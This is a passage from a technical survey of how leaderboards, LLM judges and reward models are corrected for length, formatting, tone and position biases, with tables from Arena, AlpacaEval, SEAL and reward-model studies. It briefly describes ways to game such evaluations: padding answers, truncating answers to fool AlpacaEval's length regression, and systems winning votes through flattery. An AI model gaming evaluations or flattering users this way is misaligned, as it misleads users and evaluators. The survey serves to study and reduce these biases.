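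*Rating, Judges and Fairness* notes that if an exam board assigns candidates to judges at random, it can assume that each judge's candidates are equally good on average, and so estimate the judges' severity even if no two judges rate the same candidate. In ordinary preference data, the lengths of chatbot answers are not assigned at random, so the equivalent assumption, that long and short answers are equally good on average, lacks this justification.

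Even with overlap, the raters' average severity is undetermined, so Eckes set the average of these 18 raters to zero. If all of them were half a logit too lenient, every candidate would appear half a logit better. This equal shift would not change the candidates' ranking, whereas a shared preference for long answers does change it. Eckes also warns that raters can agree closely without grading accurately, which he calls the agreement–accuracy paradox.

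### Matching options on desirability

In personality questionnaires, the nuisance attribute is how flattering each statement is. Job applicants rating themselves on "I always meet deadlines" have a reason to choose the top of the scale. One remedy is to use separate questions to measure each person's tendency to give flattering answers, then subtract it from their scores. This has generally done little to make scores more accurate. People who describe themselves as dependable often are dependable, so the subtraction removes some of the trait along with the flattery.

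A forced-choice questionnaire instead asks people to choose between statements that are about equally flattering, such as "I always meet deadlines" and "I make friends easily". The psychologist Allen Edwards built a well-known one in the 1950s. When two statements are equally flattering, the term c(x_a − x_b) is zero for any c, as with summaries of equal length, so it does not matter that some people care more than others about looking good.

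When people answer as if applying for a job, forced-choice scores usually rise less than ordinary ratings do, but they can still rise. One reason is that desirability depends on the situation. An applicant for a sales job may see that a statement about making friends is the better answer, even if people in general rate it and the alternative as equally attractive.

Matching also discards information. Suppose one person scores 2 on dependability and 1 on sociability, while another scores −1 and −2. Each person's two scores differ by 1, so both choose the dependability statement 73% of the time, although the first person is much higher on both traits. Newer models based on Thurstone's can recover some of this information, but they work best when some pairs combine a favourable statement with an unfavourable one, such as "I make friends easily" and "I often miss deadlines". Those pairs are no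 longer matched on desirability, so an applicant can easily see which answer to give.

### Counterbalancing

Order affects examiners too, at least anecdotally. In Leech and Chambers' study, the software labelled the scripts in each pack A to D, and one examiner began with a different letter each time because otherwise "all the A's" ended up in first place. The standard precaution is to show each order equally often, which psychologists call counterbalancing.

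Crossing two factors in this way can separate them. The Winsteps manual describes a study in which one group takes a test on paper before a course and on a computer after it, while a second group does the reverse. Suppose the first group improves by 0.9 logits and the second by 0.3. If the effects add, the effect of the course is half the sum, 0.6 logits, and the effect of using a computer instead of paper is half the difference, 0.3 logits. Quality and position can be separated in the same way when a judge sees a pair in both orders. The manual suggests assuming that the two groups are equally able, but this calculation doesn't need that assumption because it compares each group only with itself.

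Counterbalancing works less well when the first item changes the response to the second. In taste tests, a very sweet drink can make the next one seem less sweet, so tasters commonly rinse their mouths and wait between samples. Such effects can be large in attitude research, as in a well-known 1948 American survey that asked whether the United States should admit communist reporters and whether communist countries should admit American ones.

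| Question | "Yes" when asked first | "Yes" when asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Admit communist reporters to the United States | 37% | 73% |
| Admit American reporters to communist countries | 90% | 66% |

Coming second raised agreement with one question by about 1.5 logits and lowered agreement with the other by about 1.5. A model with a single position effect would estimate that effect as near zero, even though order changed both answers greatly. Averaging the two orders gives 55% and 78% agreement, which match neither version of the survey. People who had just answered one question probably felt obliged to treat both sides alike, and a constant κ cannot represent that effect.

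In all of this work, the model relies on the study design or outside knowledge to separate bias from the quality being measured. A many-facet model can estimate raters' severity because raters score some of the same essays, and a DIF analysis can measure one question's bias because someone has judged another question to be unbiased. Ordinary preference data provide neither a design like this nor such outside knowledge.

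## What happens when leaderboards and automated judges are adjusted for length, style and position?

A chatbot writes long replies to some prompts and short ones to others, so a leaderboard, unlike an exam board, can use regression to estimate a length coefficient from the votes alone. Arena has published rankings adjusted this way since 2024, and other evaluators have built similar corrections for human voters and LLM judges.

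### Arena's style control

LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, called the method style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features of the replies to the usual Bradley-Terry regression: length in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and the number of headers, lists and bold passages. Each feature enters as a relative difference between the two replies,

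z = (x_a − x_b) / (x_a + x_b)

which LMSYS then rescaled so that the coefficients are comparable. Replies of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33 before rescaling, while replies of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02. The full model is

logit P(a beats b) = θ_a − θ_b + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄

and a single logistic regression estimates the systems' scores θ together with the four style coefficients.

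The adjusted scores compare models as if both replies had the same length and the same amount of formatting. Every z is then zero, so only θ_a − θ_b remains. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, a lead of 0.41 logits, and A's replies are typically one standard deviation longer on the length measure. LMSYS estimated a length coefficient of 0.249. If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, length accounts for 0.25 logits of A's lead, and A would win 54% of votes at equal length.

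The table gives the coefficients for different sets of features. The last row comes from a 2025 extension that also included emoji and tone.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only (2024) | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only (2024) | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length and formatting (2024) | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length, formatting, emoji and tone (2025) | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |

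Length has by far the largest coefficient of the style features whenever it is included. When LMSYS left it out, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, because replies with lists also tend to be long. Leaving out features that nobody has measured presumably has the same effect, so part of the length coefficient of 0.249 may reflect something else that long replies have in common.

The adjustment changed the 2024 ranking a good deal. Systems can share a rank when the votes do not clearly separate them.

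| System | Unadjusted rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

After adjustment, three systems that had shared sixth place ranked 4th, 11th and 18th. LMSYS opened its post by asking why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low, contrary to many users' experience. The adjusted ranking is closer to what those users expected, which is somewhat reassuring, but their impressions also prompted the analysis.

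### How Arena adjusts its scores now

Style control is still in use. Arena released its full leaderboard history in 2026, with adjusted and unadjusted versions for text, vision, search and document tasks. The leaderboards for web development, images and video have no adjusted version. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard has shown ordinary Bradley-Terry scores by default since August 2025, because style affected votes on search replies differently from votes on ordinary chat. This exception suggests that adjusted scores were the default for chat.

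In May 2026 Arena added two comparison-level covariates to its regression, one for each of two new biases. It had begun to turn 10% of its one-to-one chats into contests between two randomly chosen systems. Voters in these contests favoured the reply on the left, and they favoured systems made by the same company as the system that had written the earlier part of the conversation. The term for the left-hand reply is the position effect κ, which applies only to this type of contest.

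The corrections for position and for the company behind the previous reply are better justified than the one for length, because Arena can put any system on the left, and the same system can follow a conversation with its own company's model or with a rival's. The same-company correction may still remove a real strength, though. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* (2025), published under the company's previous name, found that Gemini models did better in later turns when the previous winning reply also came from a Gemini model. This may be because they are better at continuing text in their own style. If so, a user who stays with one company's models would benefit, and the adjusted score leaves that benefit out.

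### Tone, emoji and loading time

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended Arena's method to emoji and tone because newer chatbots seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones. A Gemini model rated the tone of each chatbot's replies on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Adjusting for these features as well as length and formatting lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised that of Claude 3.7. The emoji coefficient was almost zero (−0.004).

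The votes determine only the differences between tone coefficients, because every reply has exactly one tone and adding the same amount to all five coefficients would leave every prediction unchanged. The estimates run from −0.043 for negative replies to 0.029 for very positive ones. The analysis describes neutral and negative tones as penalised, but the votes can show only that voters prefer positive replies to neutral ones, not whether they reward positive tone or penalise neutral tone.

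The effect of tone also depends on the prompt. Very negative replies won 65% of their contests against merely negative ones, which the analysis attributes to users who had asked for something like "Roast me". A coefficient that averages over all prompts treats the insults as style, even though they were the content those users wanted.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard with a different set of covariates. Scale runs a chat application that occasionally shows users a second reply from a rival system and asks which they prefer. The leaderboard's regression includes the differences between the two replies in token count, number of formatting elements and loading time. It also includes an intercept, which accounts for a preference for one side of the screen, and a term for the system that the user was already talking to.

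Before any adjustment, a reply 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also tended to prefer the slower reply. Scale suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but says an unmeasured difference between the replies could explain the preference. The table shows how each adjustment changed the rankings.

| System | Unadjusted | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
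|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

OpenAI's o3 gained four places from the formatting adjustment alone because its raw output often lacked Markdown, the markup that the application displays as headings and bold text. This adjustment seems reasonable because the missing markup has little to do with the quality of the answer.

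Loading time is a harder case. Scale concludes that extended thinking, in which a system reasons at length before replying, brings little benefit in everyday conversation. Before adjustment, the two versions of Opus 4.1 tied for second place, and the two versions of the older Claude Opus 4 tied for sixth. After all three adjustments, Opus 4 ranked third and its thinking version eighth. Adjusting for length alone produces the same gap. If thinking improves an answer but also makes it longer and slower to arrive, the regression may remove some of the improvement along with the effect of presentation. The adjusted ranks are therefore weak evidence against extended thinking. The original ties are better evidence because they at least show that users had no clear preference for the thinking versions as they experienced them.

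### AlpacaEval at equal length

Arena's designers cited an earlier correction to AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark. In AlpacaEval, a system answers 805 instructions, and an LLM judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline system. In 2024 both the judge and the baseline were versions of GPT-4 Turbo. The benchmark reports the system's win rate against the baseline, which developers could raise by making their systems write more.

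Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For system m, baseline b and instruction q,

logit P(m beats b) = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_q

The θ term describes the general difference in quality. The tanh function makes the effect of length level off, so a third standard deviation of extra text adds much less than the first. In the last term, γ_q is the difficulty of the instruction and the ψs describe how strongly each system's results depend on it. To calculate the adjusted win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

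To test whether this made the benchmark harder to game, they told six systems to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. The table gives each system's win rate under the two instructions. The last two columns convert the gap between them to logits, because a change of one percentage point means more near 3% than near 50%.

| System | Unadjusted, concise to detailed | Adjusted, concise to detailed | Unadjusted gap | Adjusted gap |
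|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% | 1.80 | 0.39 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% | 1.07 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% to 2.9% | 4.5% to 6.8% | 0.38 | 0.44 |

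The gap nearly disappeared for Mixtral and shrank by more than three-quarters for GPT-4 Turbo. It shrank by between a third and a half for the next three systems and grew slightly for Alpaca. A remaining gap doesn't necessarily mean the adjustment failed, since a system trying to be brief may leave out something useful.

The adjustment also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 systems, although the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena's scores were not yet adjusted for style, and its voters also liked long replies. The higher correlation therefore suggests that the adjusted benchmark matched human preferences more closely, including the preference for length, but doesn't show that it isolated quality. The correlation plausibly improved because developers had been exploiting AlpacaEval. Open models trained with RLHF, which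 tended to write long answers, lost the most from the adjustment.

A simpler correction, dividing the win rate by a function of the average length difference, did nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.96. It reduced the relative variation between concise, ordinary and detailed prompting from 26% to 15%, while the regression reduced it to 10%.

AlpacaEval's 2024 version matters today mainly for its method, which both LMSYS and Scale cite. Its baseline is several generations old, so current systems would probably beat it on most instructions, and win rates near 100% would do little to distinguish them.

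### Fifteen automated judges

The July 2026 study by Xu and colleagues looks more broadly at how LLM judges respond to style and position. Fifteen judges compared answers to factual questions in pools of 30, with exactly five entirely correct answers in each pool. The researchers added empty elaboration to some answers regardless of their quality, and showed every pair in both orders. Recall is the share of the five correct answers that ranked in the top five.

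| Judge | Elaboration (c) | Position (κ) | Recall, plain model | Recall, with bias terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 1.45 | 1.08 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.32 | −1.30 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1.00 | −2.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.98 | −0.84 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
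| GPT-5.1 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.05 | 1.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The correction raised recall by 0.20 to 0.32 for the five cheap judges at the top, so they found one or two more of the five correct answers. Seven stronger judges, including Sonnet, GPT-5.1 and Opus, already found all five, so their recall could not improve. Haiku had a slight bias against elaboration, and correcting for it made its ranking a little worse. The fifteenth judge, a small coding model, could hardly tell good answers from bad, and the correction did not help.

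The comparisons alone cannot determine c in this design. Estimating it requires assuming that quality and elaboration are unrelated, which the researchers had ensured here. The table is therefore good evidence about which judges are most susceptible to empty elaboration. It also shows how much the correction can achieve under favourable conditions, which SummEval did not offer.

Of the five cheap judges, only Llama and Qwen had individually significant gains. They judged ten pools each, while the other three judged between three and five. The mean of the five judges' average gains is 0.24 (p = 0.0005, treating the gains as independent). The seven judges with perfect recall judged only one to three pools each, and the task may have been too easy to reveal a weakness. A strong judge has little reason to rely on style when checking simple facts, but it might rely on style more when it cannot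 tell which answer is right.

Sonnet and Opus responded weakly at most to elaboration, but both strongly favoured the first answer. At a κ of 1.42, Sonnet would choose the first of two equally good answers 81% of the time. Its ranking was still perfect because each answer appeared first as often as second.

Many evaluators swap the order of the two answers and combine the verdicts. This corrects for position but not for elaboration, because an elaborate answer is elaborate in both orders. For the five cheap judges, a majority vote over the two orders gave an average recall of 0.61, the same as the plain model. With all the verdicts available, residualisation gave 0.85, the same as the joint model.

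### Where style adjustment can go wrong

Arena's regression assumes that length has the same effect on every prompt in a leaderboard. Suppose each standard deviation of length adds 0.4 logits on requests for explanations and nothing on coding questions, and the two are equally common. The regression would estimate an effect of about 0.2. A system that writes long replies only to coding questions would then lose 0.2 logits per standard deviation on those questions, even though length didn't help it there. LMArena found that its style coefficients were fairly stable over time, but it also published a breakdown by type of prompt. Fitting each type separately reduces the problem but makes the estimates less precise.

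AlpacaEval gives each system its own length coefficient, and Dubois and colleagues showed how a developer could exploit this. They cut most of a GPT-4 system's answers down to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The true win rate was 3.7%. Because the system lost when its answers were short and won when they were of normal length, the regression predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. A penalty on the length coefficient reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the true figure. A single developer has much less influence over the correction when all systems share one coefficient, as on Arena.

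The truncated answers are an extreme case of a general weakness, which is that the regression treats the association between length and winning within a system's replies as the effect of length itself. LMSYS acknowledged this and gave the example of a reasoning question, where a system that explains its steps writes more and is also more likely to be right. It hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, but the changelog that Arena has kept since July 2025 mentions none.

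The score also keeps the effect of any style that the features do not measure. Arena counts tokens and headings, but not flattery, humour or a confident tone. If a system flatters users in every reply, its θ includes the votes won by flattery. The 2025 extension suggests that this can matter, since very positive replies still did better than neutral ones after adjusting for length and formatting. Adjusting for length alone may even encourage developers to seek votes through features that the leaderboard does not yet adjust for.

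### The case for a partial adjustment

Defenders of adjustment can reply that an unadjusted leaderboard also relies on an assumption, because it sets every style coefficient to zero. This credits a system with all the votes its length and formatting attract. Few people who use the score to compare the substance of replies would defend that choice. An unadjusted score also rewards padding, and AlpacaEval results suggest that developers respond to this.

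The reply is stronger when outsiders can inspect the adjustment. LMArena publishes *arena rank*, the code that calculates its live leaderboards, including the style-controlled versions. The company also releases part of its voting data and logs changes of method under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. A critic who thinks that half the effect of length is legitimate can refit the model and subtract only half. Scale publishes its equation but keeps its votes private so that developers cannot tune their systems to them. As a result, outsiders cannot check how much the ranking depends on the chosen features.

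Publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings is easier to defend than making the adjusted one the default. The choice of adjustment hardly matters when the two agree, as they did for ChatGPT-4o in 2024, but a disagreement, as for Grok-2 mini, shows that the system's rank depends heavily on how it presents its answers. Neither ranking shows how much of Grok-2 mini's drop from 6 to 18 was warranted. If its longer replies were also more informative, the correct rank lies somewhere between the two, and it could be lower still if the model also gained from some unmeasured style.

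## Can a reward model be trained to leave the nuisance attribute out?

Adding a length term to a reward model does not by itself separate length from quality, because the network can still learn the effect of length. Any method that separates them needs an added assumption or outside information, and the separation can only be as reliable as that assumption or information.

### A separate output for length

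An early method trained a second network to capture the length bias. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used a product of experts, which multiplies the odds given by two models and so adds their scores. The main expert had about 7 billion parameters. The bias-only expert had 560 million, a higher learning rate, and input text with random noise added. The researchers trained both together on human preferences, then used only the main expert to train the policy. Neither expert was given the length of an answer, so the method assumes that a small, fast-learning model with noisy input will pick up length and that the larger one will learn quality.

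The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for a reward model based on BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for one based on LLaMA. Accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 66.9% by at most 0.6 percentage points. In one test, a policy trained with the main expert wrote answers 15% shorter than those of a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, but still 14% longer than before reinforcement learning.

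The bias-only expert probably learned more than length. In the largest BLOOMZ run it predicted 66.7% of preferences by itself, compared with 67.5% for the main expert. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures for open preference datasets in which the longer answer was chosen in 56 to 63% of pairs. A model that used only length would probably have done worse than 66.7%, so discarding this expert also discards some information about content.

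Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, named the attribute explicitly. Their reward model is one network with two output layers, or heads, which give a quality reward r_Q and a length reward r_L. The usual Bradley-Terry loss applies to the sum of the two:

ranking loss = −log σ[(r_Q + r_L)_chosen − (r_Q + r_L)_rejected]

This alone would leave the split between the heads arbitrary, so they add two penalties:

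length penalty = |corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length)

orthogonality penalty = |w_Q · w_L|

The length penalty is smallest when r_L rises in step with length and r_Q is uncorrelated with length. The orthogonality penalty pushes the two heads' weights, w_Q and w_L, toward different directions in the network's internal representation. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses r_Q as the reward.

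The length penalty applies Fan and colleagues' rule, that quality and length are uncorrelated, during training, and cannot test whether the rule is true. Suppose long answers are better than short ones by 0.5 logits on average, and the judges' taste for length adds another 0.3. Long answers then lead by 0.8 logits in apparent quality. Making r_Q uncorrelated with length moves the whole 0.8 to the length head, so r_Q rates long and short answers as equal on average. The result would be the same if all 0.8 were bias, or if all of it were merit. A correlation near zero after training shows only that the optimisation worked.

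On about 22,000 comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset, the method cut Kendall's rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. GPT-4 and eight student raters also preferred the resulting policies to policies that wrote answers of similar length but were trained on an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. This is fairly good evidence of an improvement, because a preference for longer answers cannot explain the raters' choices when the answers are similar in length.

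Even so, the quality head favored longer answers. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The quality head matched their choice in 82.4% of those pairs and in 45.4% of the pairs where they chose the shorter answer, so it must have scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of all pairs. The ordinary reward model did so in about 78%.

A reward can be uncorrelated with length and still score longer answers higher within each prompt, because the correlation pools answers to different prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words, another has answers of 400 and 500 words, and the longer answer to each prompt scores one point more than the shorter one. If the reward model also takes a third of a point off both answers to the second prompt, the correlation over the four answers is zero. The deduction leaves the gap between the two answers unchanged, so the longer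 one still scores one point more.

### Overcorrection

On other data, the same method overcorrected for length. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on WebGPT, which has 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. They compared the two-head model with length balancing, which adjusts the training data so that the chosen answer is longer by any given amount as often as it is shorter by that amount. Balancing makes much the same assumption as the length penalty. The table also includes their adaptive method and gives the average length of each trained policy's answers. The average was 198 before reinforcement learning.

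| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors, longer answer chosen | Errors, shorter answer chosen | Policy's average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19% | 64% | 261 |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44% | 37% | 125 |
| Two heads (*ODIN*) | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45% | 39% | 206 |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30% | 47% | 228 |

Both standard corrections lowered accuracy and more than doubled the error rate on pairs that Bu and colleagues call length-sensitive. Judging from the ordinary model's figures, people chose the longer answer about 59% of the time, so always picking the longer answer would have done as well as either corrected model. Accuracy also fell by six or seven points on questions from Stack Exchange and by three to six points with two other base models, though it hardly changed on a set of multi-turn dialogues.

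These figures overstate the case against correction in two ways. First, "length-sensitive" means only that people chose the longer answer, whether or not the question called for detail, so any model that stops favouring length will make more errors on such pairs. Second, accuracy is measured as agreement with the voters, so even a perfect correction would lower it. If two answers are equally good and 60% of voters pick the longer one, a model biased towards length agrees with them 60% of the time and a neutral model 50%.

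The policies give better evidence of overcorrection. The policy trained with length balancing wrote answers more than a third shorter than it had before reinforcement learning, so its reward evidently favoured brevity. When GPT-4o compared these answers with the ordinary policy's, it preferred the shorter-writing policy's in 25% of cases and the ordinary policy's in 45%. The split was nearly even for the two-head model, at 28% to 31%.

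The adaptive method keeps the length head and multiplies it by a weight that depends on the prompt:

r = r_Q + g(prompt) · r_L

The reward for length can then be large for a request to explain something and small for a factual question. GPT-4o preferred the resulting policy to the ordinary one by 37% to 28%. The reward model was more accurate than the ordinary reward model in two of five comparisons and less accurate in three, though it beat both standard corrections in all five. The value of length surely depends on the prompt, but the network learns g from the same votes as everything else. If voters reward padding in answers about cookery, g will be high for cookery, and the model will treat the padding as useful to cooks.

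### Correcting a finished reward model

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and adjust its scores. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) plot reward against length for a large batch of answers, fit a smooth curve, and subtract it. Suppose answers of 500 characters average a reward of 1.0 and answers of 1,500 characters average 2.2. If a long answer scores 2.5 and a short one scores 1.6, subtracting these averages leaves 0.3 and 0.6, so the short answer now ranks higher. They assume that the true difference in quality averages zero for any pair of lengths. This is Fan and colleagues' rule again, with a curve instead of a straight line. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* also fits a curve, but learns it with a small auxiliary network.

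Across 33 reward models, smoothing cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02 on the benchmark RewardBench. A fixed penalty per character cut it only to 0.21. Combining smoothing with the fixed penalty raised accuracy by an average of 3.1 points. Smoothing alone made five of the models worse, by about one point at most. Correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor. A developer can also choose to subtract only part of the curve.

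A test on RM-Bench shows how average accuracy can hide overcorrection. The benchmark presents every correct and incorrect answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in "Easy" pairs, the styles match in "Normal" pairs, and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style in "Hard" pairs. Style carries no information about correctness, so a reward model that ignored it would score about the same on all three kinds of pairs. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* reports accuracy on each kind for two reward models, GRM and FsfairX, and for a method that edits individual neurons.

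| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM | Smoothing | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| GRM | Neuron editing | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Smoothing | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Neuron editing | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

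Smoothing worked almost perfectly for GRM. For FsfairX, it turned a strong preference for elaborate answers into a clear preference for plain ones, and overall accuracy did not change. This overcorrection may have occurred because the curve pools answers to different prompts, and a reward model adds an arbitrary constant for each prompt. If FsfairX happens to add larger constants for prompts with long answers, the curve is too steep and the correction too large. Subtracting each prompt's average reward and average length before fitting the curve would avoid this.

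Neuron editing had little effect. The researchers looked for neurons whose activity tracked length or one of four other features of style, such as bold text, and fixed each one at its median value. The method assumes that these neurons carry little besides style. On RewardBench pairs where the better answer was shorter, neuron editing raised FsfairX's accuracy only from 77.9% to 78.0%, while smoothing raised it to 86.0%. The researchers edited fewer than one in a thousand of FsfairX's neurons, a number they chose by accuracy on a validation set, which may have favoured editing few. The method avoids the trade-off between Easy and Hard pairs mainly because it corrects very little.

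Fein and colleagues use a linear probe, and their method draws on better information. They take the network's final internal representation h of verbose correct answers and of concise correct answers to the same mathematics problems, and compute the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length one, this difference is a direction p that stands for verbosity. They then remove it from every representation:

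h′ = h − (p · h)p

If the reward is a weighted sum w · h, as it is in most reward models, the correction amounts to

r′ = r − (w · p)(p · h)

Here p · h measures the answer's verbosity as the network represents it, and w · p is the weight the network gives to verbosity. This weight can be negative, so the same procedure can correct a model that favours long answers or one that penalises them. The procedure assumes that extra words in a correct answer add no value and that one direction captures them. It doesn't assume that long answers are no better than short ones in general, because the probe comes from pairs in which both answers are correct.

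For an older reward model that favoured length, the probe cut the correlation with length from 0.61 to 0.07 on the benchmark RewardBench 2. For a newer one that penalised verbosity, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.31, further from zero but in the right direction to offset the penalty. Mean accuracy over five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Accuracy at choosing the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

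The probe does not carry over to every setting, and Fein and colleagues built a new one for general chat prompts instead of reusing the mathematical one. They found no single direction that removed the habit of agreeing with users without also removing useful agreement. Choosing the best of 64 answers tests the method under at least mild optimisation, which is more than many methods face. *Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 published works on such corrections and finds none that reports enough evidence to show that a bias was removed rather than moved to another attribute.

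### A comparison on checkable answers

Several methods can also be compared on math problems, where voters' tastes play no part. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They had a language model pad individual steps without changing the reasoning, and the padded steps scored higher. Their correction combines a fixed penalty per token, a bias estimator with noisy input like the bias-only expert's, and correlation penalties like those of the two-head model. In the table, each reward model picks one of 16 solutions that Llama-3-70B wrote for each problem from two test sets.

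| Correction | MATH500 accuracy | Average length | GSM-Plus accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 556 | 71.0% | 325 |
| Penalty per token | 44.8% | 495 | 71.5% | 300 |
| Product of experts | 45.8% | 436 | 72.5% | 303 |
| Adaptive length head | 43.0% | 595 | 72.2% | 364 |
| Smoothing | 39.0% | 591 | 69.6% | 300 |
| *CoLD* | 49.2% | 313 | 73.8% | 203 |

Smoothing lowered accuracy by nearly six points on the harder set. A step that is too short often fails to make a valid argument, so correctness and length are probably related here, contrary to the method's assumption. The combined method chose much shorter solutions that were also right more often, so reducing a preference for length need not lower accuracy. Its advantage was smaller with solutions from two weaker models, between 0.2 and 1.9 points. Its designers ran all the competing methods themselves, and other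 researchers had developed most of those methods for scoring whole answers.

### Changing the training pairs

If the training data do not separate length from quality, a developer can add pairs that do. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs of responses designed to separate content quality from verbosity. Such counterfactual pairs add the information from paired rendering to the training data. Like tie training, they depend on rewrites that change the length without adding or removing anything of value.

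Response-conditioned comparisons hold the answer fixed and vary the requested length. A 100-word answer should score higher when the user asks for fewer than 150 words than when the user asks for at least 300. These comparisons can teach a network to distinguish the length a user wants from the length a judge prefers. They do not show how much length should count when the prompt doesn't mention it.

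In September 2026 Wang, Donoway and Murfet published a method that adds no pairs and instead changes the weight of each existing one. They first train a reward model as usual, then sample many slightly different versions of its weights. For each version they record the loss on every training pair and on each part of RM-Bench. If the loss on some training pair tends to be low in the same versions as the loss on Hard pairs, giving that training pair more weight should improve accuracy on Hard pairs. In symbols, the estimated influence of training pair j on benchmark loss i is

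χ_ij = −Cov(benchmark loss i, loss on pair j − average training loss)

where the covariance runs over the sampled versions. The researchers specify the change they want, which is worse performance on Easy pairs and better performance on Hard ones, and solve for the weights that should produce it. They then train a new reward model on the reweighted data.

The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over five runs. The three-part target uses only the Easy, Normal and Hard losses, and the fifteen-part target also separates them by subject.

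| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Three-part target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen-part target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

The three-part target cut the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard pairs from 45 points to 17. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points on Normal pairs, where style gives no help, so the reward model relied less on style but did not get better at judging content. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 and 4.3 points.

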